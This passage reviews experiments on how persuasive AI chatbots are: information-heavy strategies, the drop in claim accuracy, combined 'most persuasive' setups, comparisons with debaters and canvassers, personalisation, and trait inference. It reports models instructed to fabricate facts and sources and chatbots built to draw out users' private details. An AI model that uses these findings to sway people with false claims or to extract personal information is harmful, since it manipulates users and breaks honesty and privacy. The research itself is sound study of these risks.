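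Researchers assigned strategies at random, which establishes that the information strategy itself makes models more persuasive, but not that the extra claims are the reason. A model told to use facts may also write longer replies, sound more confident and ask fewer questions. To isolate the effect of claims, researchers would have to vary the number of claims at random while keeping length, tone and quality of argument the same. Testing more than two levels would show whether the twentieth claim adds as much as the fifth.

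*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) comes closer to such a test. It reports two experiments with 2,193 American adults who each named a conspiracy theory they believed. In the basic version, a model argued against the theory with reasons and evidence. The researchers then changed one feature at a time. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made little difference, and neither did instructing the model to inform instead of persuade. The effect fell substantially only when the researchers forbade the model to use evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, so that it could say the theory was false but had to persuade by other means.

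This is good evidence that the content of the argument matters, and that a warm manner and a fluent style cannot replace it. It is weaker evidence for the claim-counting account, because the model lost its reasoning along with its facts. Another result counts somewhat against that account. When Costello and colleagues told the model to be brief, its replies shrank by about half and presumably made fewer claims, but it remained about as persuasive. However, only 137 people were in that condition, and the researchers had chosen group sizes to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a loss of a fifth. Conspiracy theories are also mostly about what happened, so facts may matter more there than in an argument about how high taxes should be.

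A result with human persuaders is similarly inconclusive. In a 2026 comparison of AI with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 elite debaters using the AI that had beaten them. After coaching, the debaters made 54% more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive (+1.0 pp, interval −0.5 to 2.5). This is little evidence against the information account, because the increase was only about 1.6 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp each, these would add 0.5 pp, far too little for the experiment to detect. The test that slowed the AI to human speed does not isolate the effect of claims either, because it also shortened the AI's replies.

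### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search score every claim the models made for accuracy, from 0 to 100, and counted scores above 50 as accurate. By this standard, 81% of all claims were accurate. The share fell, sometimes steeply, when a model was told to use the information strategy. The table gives results from the final experiment, with the average for the other seven strategies first and the information strategy second.

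| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Persuasive effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Training had similar effects. The reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points in the Llama models. The share fell by 12.5 points between the two versions of GPT-4o.

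Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the absolute accuracy figures. GPT-4.5's claims were 70% accurate in the second experiment and 81% accurate in the third, although both drew on the same set of political positions. The automated ratings agreed well with the two human fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), but all 198 messages in that check came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check did not test how well the ratings work for Grok-3, whose claims were much less accurate.

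Some changes that make a model more persuasive do not make it less accurate. Among open models with the same post-training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The share of accurate claims rose by about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Imitation training raised accuracy by 4.9 points and left persuasiveness roughly unchanged. A developer could therefore make a model more accurate without making it less persuasive, at least at the level of these models. Accuracy falls as persuasiveness rises when an instruction or training method pushes a model to produce more claims or more persuasive replies and nothing rewards accuracy.

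### Do false claims persuade?

Inaccuracy could be part of how these models persuade, since an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. In that case, correcting false claims would make the models less persuasive. Or inaccuracy could be a by-product, because a model that has to produce 25 facts about bus fares may run out of well-established ones and add doubtful ones. A model that checked its facts might then be just as persuasive, and harder to object to.

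Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether fabrication increases persuasiveness by telling Llama 405B to use fabricated information. This did not make it more persuasive than the ordinary information strategy did (estimated change −0.73 pp, interval −1.74 to 0.28). But the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.5 points, from about 75% to 73%, whereas the ordinary information strategy lowered the accuracy of the newer GPT-4o by 16 points. The experiment therefore cannot show how persuasive a conversation full of skilful inventions would be.

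A comparison across conditions also suggests that inaccuracy is a by-product of making models more persuasive rather than a cause of their persuasiveness. In the final experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 pp more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none. In none of the experiments did inaccurate claims significantly increase persuasion once the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims. These are again associations, and a model that makes many false claims may persuade poorly for other reasons. Still, they agree with the early results in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), where AI persuaders succeeded 82% of the time when arguing for the truth and 60% when arguing for a falsehood, although the gap had nearly closed by the final trials.

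False claims can do harm even when they are only a by-product of persuasion. Someone who accepts a policy after hearing ten good reasons and five false ones, and believes all of them, ends up with five false beliefs, whether or not the false reasons helped persuade them.

### The most persuasive combination

To estimate how persuasive someone could make a language model by combining every method, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the effect of each combination of language model, instruction, post-training and personalisation. They then took the 500 conversations with the highest predictions and measured how far those participants' views had actually moved. They based each prediction on data that excluded that conversation, so that its own chance result could not help it get selected.

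The selected conversations shifted views by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 points for the average condition, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30.0% of these were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. Hackenburg and colleagues had reported an inaccurate share of 29.7% in the July 2025 preprint.

This figure is the best result from the methods and models of early 2025, and later systems could exceed it. It is barely higher than the 15.4 and 15.5 pp that the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 achieved with the information strategy. An ordinary user could therefore have achieved nearly the same effect without training anything, by choosing a good model and telling it to use facts.

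### What a curve based on size leaves out

In the final experiment, GPT-4.5 was 5.0 percentage points more persuasive when instructed to use the information strategy than when instructed to use the other seven. On the line fitted to all models, a gain that large would require more than a thousand times the compute. An evaluator who tested GPT-4.5 with a poorly chosen instruction would therefore underestimate its persuasiveness by more than any foreseeable increase in size would add.

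The choice of instruction can also distort comparisons between models. The information strategy raised the older GPT-4o's persuasiveness by only 1.9 pp, so GPT-4.5's lead over it was 2.0 pp with the other strategies and 5.1 pp with information. A test with one fixed instruction may hide most of the difference between two generations. To track persuasiveness, evaluators need to try several strategies on every model, report the best result as well as the average, and repeat the test when a developer updates a model without changing its size. Recording the number and accuracy of claims would help explain why a score changed.

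*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message from a newer model, nearly three times the 0.70 that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The paper suggests that the newer model is the most obvious explanation, but different instructions could account for some of the gap. The lower figure is an average across all of the earlier study's conditions, including strategies such as deep canvassing that produced few claims.

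There is not yet a curve relating persuasiveness to post-training, as there is for compute. The two versions of GPT-4o give a single comparison over seven months. It shows that a developer can change a model's persuasiveness substantially in that time, but it does not establish that later updates will keep adding half a point a month.

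## Are newer models more persuasive than older ones, and than people?

The two versions of GPT-4o are only seven months apart. Comparisons with human persuaders go back further, to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In these comparisons, language models have gone from matching amateur writers to beating world-class debaters. Some of that improvement comes from better models, but researchers also gave the later models longer conversations, better instructions and different human opponents. Those changes can add as many points as the AI's lead over the debaters.

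### Level with amateur writers

In April 2024, Anthropic compared five of its models with human writers. Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku came from its line of small, cheap models, and Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus from its line of large ones. Each model wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on issues that few people have firm views about, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration. For each claim, three people also wrote one argument each, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. Readers rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and then rated their agreement again.

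Within each model line, every new model was more persuasive than the one before. The human writers scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant.

This was a fairer test of model generations than a comparison between laboratories, because one company put all its models through the same procedure. But the measurements were coarse. Only three people rated each argument, and most readers changed their rating by one point or not at all. Anthropic also showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings barely changed, which rules out careless answering. However, as Anthropic acknowledged, someone with no firm view on space exploration may still raise their rating because they think the researchers expect it. This would inflate the scores of humans and models alike, so it casts more doubt on the size of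 the effects than on the ranking.

Anthropic averaged each model's results over four sets of instructions. The most persuasive set allowed the model to invent facts and sources. Hackenburg and colleagues later found no gain in persuasiveness when they told Llama 405B to fabricate, although that instruction hardly changed the model's accuracy.

GPT-3 had already matched amateur writers before 2024 in two studies that Anthropic cites, one on policies such as smoking bans and the other on propaganda. Claude 2 was a much stronger model than GPT-3, yet it scored below the human writers in Anthropic's test. GPT-3 was probably not more persuasive than Claude 2, since the studies used different human standards. One compared GPT-3 with existing propaganda, while Anthropic's test compared the models with people writing for a bonus.

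### Seven studies and no trend

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. It searched for studies up to May 2025 that compared the two directly, and only seven met its criteria. These gave 12 estimates from 17,422 participants. On average the models were 0.02 standard deviations (SD) more persuasive, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

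The researchers also found no significant difference between models in how they performed relative to their human opponents. On this measure, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did 0.06 SD worse than the GPT-4 models (interval from 0.25 worse to 0.12 better), and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 did 0.10 SD worse (interval from 0.30 worse to 0.10 better).

These intervals are too wide to rule out a substantial trend. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the GPT-4 models could have outperformed GPT-3 by more than seven percentage points (pp) without the analysis detecting it. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a tenfold increase in computation adds only 1.6 pp.

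The models had done different tasks, so larger samples would not have solved the problem. All five estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 come from single messages, and all three for Claude come from conversations. GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its messages were about health, while its conversations were political debates, in one case with personal data about the opponent. A difference between two models in this collection could just as well be due to format or topic.

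When the researchers adjusted for format and topic together, the order reversed, with the GPT-3 models estimated to be 0.22 SD more persuasive than the GPT-4 models. They advise considerable caution about this result because the calculation fits six numbers to 12 estimates. The reversal is better evidence that the data cannot support the adjustment than that GPT-3 was more persuasive.

The human comparison also varied. Some models were compared with human-written messages, some with a live opponent, and one with people who earned money for steering others' answers in a quiz. Each estimate is the model's effect minus the human one, so a weaker human comparison makes the model look more persuasive. The average estimate did rise over the years, from slightly below human performance to slightly above it. The researchers suggest this may reflect the move towards conversations and personalisation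 more than better models.

### Debaters and canvassers

Until 2025, most of the human persuaders in these studies were amateurs. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much stronger persuaders for their comparison with experts, published in June 2026 and revised in November. The experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and included 295 human persuaders.

In the first three studies, participants rated one of ten British policies, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the pension age. Software then matched them at random with a person or a model for a text conversation, without telling them which. The typical conversation lasted six exchanges and 14 minutes. Afterwards they rated the policy again, on three questions, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 0 to 100.

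| Human persuaders | Selection and preparation | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Recruited online without selection | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Won a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Competed at world championships; held about five practice conversations each | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers; received the topics a week ahead | 5.9 |

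The 56 debaters included four world champions. Expert persuaders could choose their issues, research them in advance and win bonuses of £1,000. The 19 canvassers also earned £140 an hour. Lack of motivation therefore probably does not explain their defeat.

The canvassers moved people by 6.9 percentage points, and AI moved them by about 12.8, nearly twice as much. The difference was 5.9 points (interval 4.3 to 7.5). Dropout does not explain the result. In the first two studies, people were somewhat less likely to leave a conversation with an AI, but AI's lead remained above zero even under the worst-case assumptions about those who left.

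The experienced canvassers did no better against AI than the tournament winners. A canvasser's skill may depend on voice, face and timing, which don't carry over to typing. AI also beat canvassers from the same firm at raising money for charity. In both cases, Hackenburg and colleagues measured AI's lead immediately after the conversation. The persuasive effects of both humans and AI faded substantially over the following months.

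### Does AI argue better, or just say more?

Hackenburg and colleagues next tried to close the gap by coaching the human debaters. A coaching tool let them practise against the AI, read its instructions and review their own past conversations, each marked with how far the listener had moved. At any point in a transcript, they could also see what the AI would have said in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 pp after the coaching.

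That is an average, and one or two of the debaters may have been as persuasive as the AI. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per group of persuaders, or roughly 23 per coached debater. With so few conversations, the margin of error on one debater's effect is probably about 7 percentage points either way, which is larger than the average gap between the debaters and the AI.

The researchers then slowed the AI down. They aimed for messages of 51 words after a delay of 92 seconds, to match the debaters' own averages. The models did not keep reliably to a word limit, so the researchers recalculated the target each day:

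new target = (51 − share of sample collected × average length so far) ÷ (1 − share of sample collected).

For example, if a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of the sample, its next target would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words. Individual messages varied in length, but the overall average was close to the debaters'.

Limiting the AI to this speed and length cut its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0. It made about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each dropped by nearly 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation dropped by only about half as much, and it seemed more human.

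Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the persuasiveness of all the groups of humans and versions of the AI. The number of claims they made, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation. After adjusting for it, the researchers found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and AI.

AI's advantage in these conversations therefore seems to come mostly from making more claims. The slowed AI tied with the coached debaters, even though it still made about 12 claims per conversation and they made fewer than five in messages of about the same length. Claim for claim, the debaters may even have been more persuasive. When the analysis included the slowed AI, people were 1.4 pp more persuasive than AI for the same number of claims, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero.

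The tie may still understate what a model can do in 50 words. The slowed AI used the same information-heavy strategy as before, which suits long replies. It also had no practice at this length, while the debaters had hours of it. A model told to choose its single best point, or trained to write short messages, might have done better.

Whether it is fair to slow the AI down depends on what the comparison is for. In a real text conversation nobody makes the AI wait, so its speed is part of what makes it persuasive. But people argue much more slowly by typing than by speaking. Fifty-one words in 92 seconds is 33 words a minute, including time to read and think, whereas people commonly speak at around 150. The experiment also stopped the human persuaders from pasting text or typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this kept out AI-written text but may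 also have slowed people who would normally paste prepared answers. In speech, people would recover much of the lost speed, and AI's lead might shrink.

More information was not always more accurate. On average, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

### Why beating better people does not prove that models improved

The 2024 test against amateurs and the 2026 test against champion debaters differed in much more than the models and the quality of their opponents, so the two results don't by themselves show that newer models are more persuasive.

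| When researchers ran or published the test | What the AI did | Its instructions | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published April 2024 | Wrote one message of about 250 words | Four different sets, averaged | Amateurs wrote a message of the same length |
| August 2025 | Held a conversation | Half a plain request, half an information strategy | Appeared in a campaign video of under a minute |
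| October 2025 to May 2026 | Held a conversation | An information strategy | Held a conversation by typing |

In the earlier political experiments, GPT-4o gained 2.9 pp from conversation and another 1.9 or 3.6 pp, depending on the version, from the information strategy. Together, these changes in format and instructions added about 5 or 6 pp, more than AI's lead over the elite debaters. People would also gain from a longer conversation, but much less, because they cannot type fast enough to fill it with facts. The same model could therefore have tied with amateurs in the first kind of test and beaten debaters in the last without improving.

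AI's measured lead over humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Replacing random laypeople with elite debaters cut the lead by 3.6 percentage points, about the same as the gap in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o.

Models still appear to have become more persuasive, even without the advantage of writing more than their human opponents. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus tied with amateurs when its messages were the same length as theirs. In 2026, newer models tied with coached debaters, who are better persuaders than amateurs, when their messages were about the same length. The comparison is rough, because the amateurs could take their time over a single essay, while the debaters had to type under pressure.

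Campaign advertisements are a more consistent benchmark, because a video is the same every time. An earlier experiment had found that conversations with an older Claude model were no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. In August 2025, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* repeated the comparison with newer models. The issue was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that American state colleges charge residents. Conversations with AI raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and a 43-second video raised it by 13.5. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with the expert study's results, which are points on a 0–100 scale.

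Even the video's estimated effect depended on who took part. On the second issue, a higher minimum wage, a fault stopped the opposing video from loading, so the researchers used its effect from the earlier experiment, 9.7 pp. The earlier participants were less liberal, and adjusting for this and other differences between the samples reduced the figure to 5.9 pp. The new models achieved 13.6 pp, so the adjustment nearly doubled their estimated lead over the video, from 3.9 pp to 7.7 pp.

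### The same test on successive models

A more direct approach is to give old and new models the same task, without comparing them with people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks* came close to this. In November 2025 it repeated its August experiment with newer models from three developers. Both experiments included Grok 4, so we can check how much the results for the same model changed. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of people who took the AI's side, with 95 per cent intervals.

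| Models, August → November | For lower tuition fees, August | November | Against a higher minimum wage, August | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 (19.8 to 25.1) | 31.4 (26.9 to 35.9) | 15.9 (13.6 to 18.2) | 16.2 (13.2 to 19.2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 20.9 (18.4 to 23.3) | 25.2 (20.8 to 29.6) | 14.1 (11.8 to 16.4) | 13.4 (10.4 to 16.3) |
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 19.0 (16.4 to 21.6) | 22.5 (18.0 to 27.0) | 11.7 (9.5 to 13.9) | 14.0 (11.0 to 17.0) |
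| Grok 4 → Grok 4 | 18.8 (16.2 to 21.4) | 19.1 (14.8 to 23.5) | 12.7 (10.6 to 14.8) | 10.2 (7.2 to 13.3) |

In August the AI argued one side to everybody, including people who already agreed or had no view, whereas in November it argued only with people who disagreed. This change in audience could have raised or lowered the results, because opponents have further to move but undecided people are easier to win over. Between the two rounds, Grok 4's persuasive effect rose by 0.3 percentage points on tuition fees and fell by 2.5 points on the minimum wage, which gives a rough idea of how much the change mattered.

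Subtracting Grok 4's change from the others leaves a gain for every newer model. On tuition fees, Claude gains 8.7 pp, Gemini 4.0 and GPT 3.2. On the minimum wage, Claude gains 2.8 pp, Gemini 1.8 and GPT 4.8. Only Claude's gain on tuition fees exceeds a cautious margin of error, which is about 7 pp for tuition fees and 5 pp for the minimum wage. GPT's gain on the minimum wage comes close.

All six comparisons show a gain, but the gains are not independent evidence of a trend. All three on each issue depend on the same measurement of Grok 4, so if Grok 4 happened to do badly in November, every other model would appear to have improved. The Gemini comparison also mixes a change of generation with a change of product line, because Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to Google's faster, cheaper line. The results suggest a modest improvement from one generation to the next, but they are too imprecise to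 show how fast persuasiveness is rising. Even precise results from two releases a few months apart would be a poor basis for a yearly rate.

The ranking also depends on the instructions the models receive. Each AI followed either a plain request to persuade or the information strategy that had worked best for earlier models, in the exact wording Hackenburg and colleagues had used. In the November results, averaged over both issues and both sides of each, the two instructions gave nearly opposite results for GPT-5.

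| Model | Plain request (pp) | Information strategy (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 was the most persuasive of the four with the plain request and the least persuasive with the information strategy. GPT-4.1 had also done worse with the information strategy in August, by 4.4 percentage points. The averages vary considerably between issues, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but an evaluator who tried only one instruction could have ranked GPT-5 either first or last. The earlier finding that facts persuade best did not carry over to OpenAI's next generation in this test.

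The expert study tested six models from several generations. Hackenburg and colleagues call Claude Opus 4.6 the consistently best-performing model. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, lists Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 as the strongest persuaders, followed by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he gives no margins of error, so the order below first place should be treated with some caution. If it is right, Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which both came out later, so newer models are not always more persuasive than older ones from another developer.

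GPT-5.4 may have ranked lower than it would have with a plain request, because all six models used the information strategy in the political conversations, and that strategy made Claude more persuasive but roughly halved the effect of GPT-5. Not every model was tested in every study, and some of the differences between models may come from when they were tested and on whom. Across developers, a model's release date is a weak guide to how persuasive it is, but among Claude models, newer ones have more consistently done better. Each generation was more persuasive than the last in Anthropic's 2024 test, and Sonnet 4.5 was more persuasive than Sonnet 4 on at least one of two issues in 2025.

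## Does tailoring a message to the individual make it more persuasive?

In the largest experiments, giving a model personal information about the people it was trying to persuade added less than half a percentage point (pp) to its effect. Some smaller experiments found much larger gains, though often for consumer products or against a weaker comparison. Many researchers had feared that tailoring would make language models far more persuasive. The human and AI persuaders in the comparison with experts argued with strangers, but a chatbot that someone uses every day may know their age, job, politics and worries, and it can write a different argument for every user at almost no cost.

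### Advertisements matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people. In the first six, GPT-3 or ChatGPT wrote messages for types of people, not individuals. One instruction was to write an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". The researchers then measured participants' personalities or political outlook and tested whether people preferred the messages written for their own type. Extraverts preferred the advertisements for extraverts, and people open to new experiences preferred those for open people, but matching on agreeableness made no difference. Across all seven experiments, 20 of the 33 effects were statistically significant. Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit particular personalities did not noticeably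 weaken the preference.

These comparisons cannot show whether tailoring beats a good general message. If introverts dislike an advertisement full of parties, extraverts will appear to prefer it even if they would like a generic one just as much. Matz and colleagues acknowledge this problem and added generic advertisements in their final experiment. ChatGPT wrote a tailored advertisement for each of 297 people, based on that person's most unusual trait in an earlier survey. People who saw the tailored version for a weekend in Rome said they would pay $117 more than people who saw a generic one, on a scale up to $2,000. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations (SD) (interval 0.01 to 0.47). For Nike trainers it was $5 on a scale up to $150, which could easily be due to chance.

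*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* reports a similar preference for matched political advertisements. The researchers chose ten real Facebook advertisements from 2019 to 2021 and used a language model to score how much each would appeal to people high in openness. In samples of 440 and 804 people, participants rated an advertisement as more persuasive the closer its score was to their own openness score. They did not report whether the advertisements changed their minds.

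### Debates with and without personal data

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, measured changes of opinion directly. They had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, which lasted about ten minutes.

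GPT-4 with personal data was the most persuasive opponent. Participants had 81.2% higher odds of ending up in closer agreement with it than with a human who had no data (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which was not a statistically significant increase. Human opponents given personal data did no better than those without it, perhaps because they had only minutes to read it and work out how to use it.

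The 81.2% increase combines the effect of personalisation with any advantage GPT-4 already had over a human, although it is often quoted as the effect of personalisation alone. Dividing the odds ratio with personal data by the one without it (1.812 ÷ 1.219) gives 1.49, so the data raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. This difference was only just significant (P = 0.04).

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a large rise in odds can be a much smaller rise in percentage points. Suppose half of the people who debate an uninformed human end up rating their agreement with the opponent at 4 or more. The odds are 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1. Personalised GPT-4 multiplies the odds by 1.812, which raises the share to 1.812 ÷ 2.812 = 64.4%. The table repeats the calculation for two other starting points.

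| Share agreeing after debating a human | After debating GPT-4 without data | After debating GPT-4 with data | Added by the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 9.5 pp |
| 25% | 28.9% | 37.7% | 8.8 pp |
| 10% | 11.9% | 16.8% | 4.8 pp |

Salvi and colleagues also report that personalised GPT-4 would be more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of comparisons, excluding ties. This does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 64.4% of people.

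The table shows shares of people above a cut-off, but most of the political experiments report average movement on a 0–100 scale. Salvi and colleagues also report an average, though they consider it less suitable for their data. Personalised GPT-4 moved people 0.36 points further than a human did on the 1–5 scale, which equals 9 pp on a 0–100 scale (0.36 ÷ 4). If the personal data accounted for the same proportion of this difference as of the increase in odds (about two-thirds on a logarithmic scale), it added roughly 6 pp.

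That would be a large effect, but only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. The P-value of 0.04 implies that the true value of the 9.5 pp estimate in the first row of the table could be anything from less than 1 pp to about 18 pp.

### Political messages and conversations

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested the same model on many more people and found no benefit from tailoring. The 8,587 American participants first reported ten facts about themselves, including their age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote most of them a message of about 200 words on one of four political issues. Some messages used between one and nine of the reader's attributes, some used attributes that did not belong to the reader, and some were generic. The table gives the effect of each kind of message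 compared with no message.

| Issue | Tailored to the reader (pp) | Tailored to wrong attributes (pp) | Generic (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

On average, the generic messages were slightly more persuasive than the tailored ones, though the difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226). Each further attribute used for tailoring added 0.13 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

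In the NATO results, correctly tailored messages beat wrongly tailored ones by 4.7 pp, but the generic message beat both. A researcher who compared only the tailored messages would conclude that personalisation works very well, while one who compared them with the generic message would conclude the opposite. Most of the comparisons by Matz and colleagues were of the first kind, between matched and mismatched messages.

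The most precise estimate comes from the conversation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tried three ways of using personal information. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial rating of the issue and a written explanation of it. In the second, they trained models on conversations, about half of which included this information and nine other facts, such as the participant's age, ideology, trust in AI and how much the issue mattered to them. In the third, a reward model used the same information to choose the reply most likely to persuade the participant.

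Together, these methods added 0.43 pp to the persuasive effect (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1 pp. The gain is real but tiny compared with the average condition's effect of 9.4 pp. At that study's rate of 0.30 pp per factual claim, personalisation added about as much as one or two more claims. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that customised messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

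### Why the results differ

Differences in the models' ability do not explain the conflict between these studies. Matz and colleagues found benefits from tailoring with GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT, both weaker than GPT-4. The studies by Salvi and colleagues and by Hackenburg and Margetts both used GPT-4 but reached different results.

A more likely reason is how much the untailored model could say. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little space, the model's choice of point matters a great deal, and a few facts about the listener could help it choose. The researchers suspect that the benefit came from the issues GPT-4 raised, because its style was much the same with and without the personal data. A model that can make 20 claims in a conversation will probably cover whatever the listener cares about without tailoring.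 The untailored debates were also a weak baseline, because in every condition except personalised GPT-4, participants tended to move towards the side they had argued, and so away from their opponent.

The kind of information also matters, because age, gender and party are a poor guide to why a particular person opposes a policy. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may misjudge what members of a group believe, or stereotype them, and so write something off-putting. But this cannot fully explain why tailoring helps so little, because giving a model people's own reasons for their views did little to make it more persuasive in the conversation study.

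Perhaps those reasons added little because the participants went on to talk to the model. Someone who says "I can't afford higher bus fares" has told the model what to address, whether or not it received a profile beforehand. The untailored model therefore also adapts to the individual, so the 0.43 pp measures only the benefit of knowing about people in advance. Adapting during the conversation may add much more, and could be part of why conversations persuade better than static messages. To measure this effect, researchers could compare a normal conversation with one in which the model gives equally long replies that ignore what the person writes.

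Products may also suit personalisation better than policies do. An advertisement for Rome can truthfully promise nightlife to one traveller and museums to another, but the best argument for supporting NATO may be the best for nearly everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research in which political messages changed the views of different groups by similar amounts. Even among products, Matz and colleagues found a clear benefit only for the holiday, possibly because a trip has more features to emphasise than a pair of shoes.

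Finally, some outcomes are easier to shift than others. In a preregistered experiment, Matz and colleagues showed each participant one iPhone advertisement and one political speech. Participants rated the matched versions as more effective, but the amounts they were willing to spend or donate did not differ significantly. Akbulut and colleagues also attribute some of the conflict between these studies to differences in how they define and carry out personalisation.

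For political persuasion, the conversation study's estimate of 0.43 percentage points deserves the most weight, because the study had a far larger sample and compared tailored messages with those of a capable model that lacked only the personal information. Tailoring may still help in some cases. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts say they expect other experiments to find an advantage, and note that their own result came from one model and one set of instructions. The evidence for products is more favourable, but it rests mainly on one comparison with generic advertisements, in which tailored ones did better for one of two products.

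### Inferring traits from what people write

In every experiment that asked a model to tailor its words to a known individual, the personal information came from questionnaires. In ordinary use, a model would have to infer much of this information. Models are better at such inference, a separate skill from tailoring, than the small gains from personalisation might suggest.

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two models on posts from online forums. Both could reliably identify a writer's political alignment, even from discussions that were not explicitly political. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers combined guesses from many posts by the same person and gave more weight to the more confident ones.

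For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), researchers asked models to describe each participant's personality and politics from that person's own conversations with them. Participants judged most of the descriptions accurate, especially those of personality. These judgments may be generous, since people tend to recognise themselves in vague descriptions. The models declined to guess about politics far more often than about personality, probably because people's requests revealed less about their politics.

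*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested how well the open model Llama 3.3 70B could infer users' country, gender and age bracket from chat logs after researchers had removed identifying details. On a scale where 1 means no errors, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. It reached its final answers for country and gender within the first 5% of a user's history.

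The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It tended to classify users who discussed technical topics as men and users who wrote fluent English as American. It classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as American or British, and it did not correctly identify any user over 45. A high average score can therefore hide many errors about particular groups. Such errors would matter to a persuader because, in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages tailored to the wrong attributes were only half as persuasive as generic ones.

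The UK government's AI Security Institute has also studied inference. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists inference among the abilities the institute's researchers have demonstrated in two years of work with over 80,000 participants.

A chatbot can also get personal information by asking the user for it. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* describes chatbots that researchers built from Mistral and Llama models and instructed to draw out private details. Some asked directly, some offered the user a benefit, and some appeared to confide in the user. These chatbots got people to reveal up to 12.5 times as much personal information.

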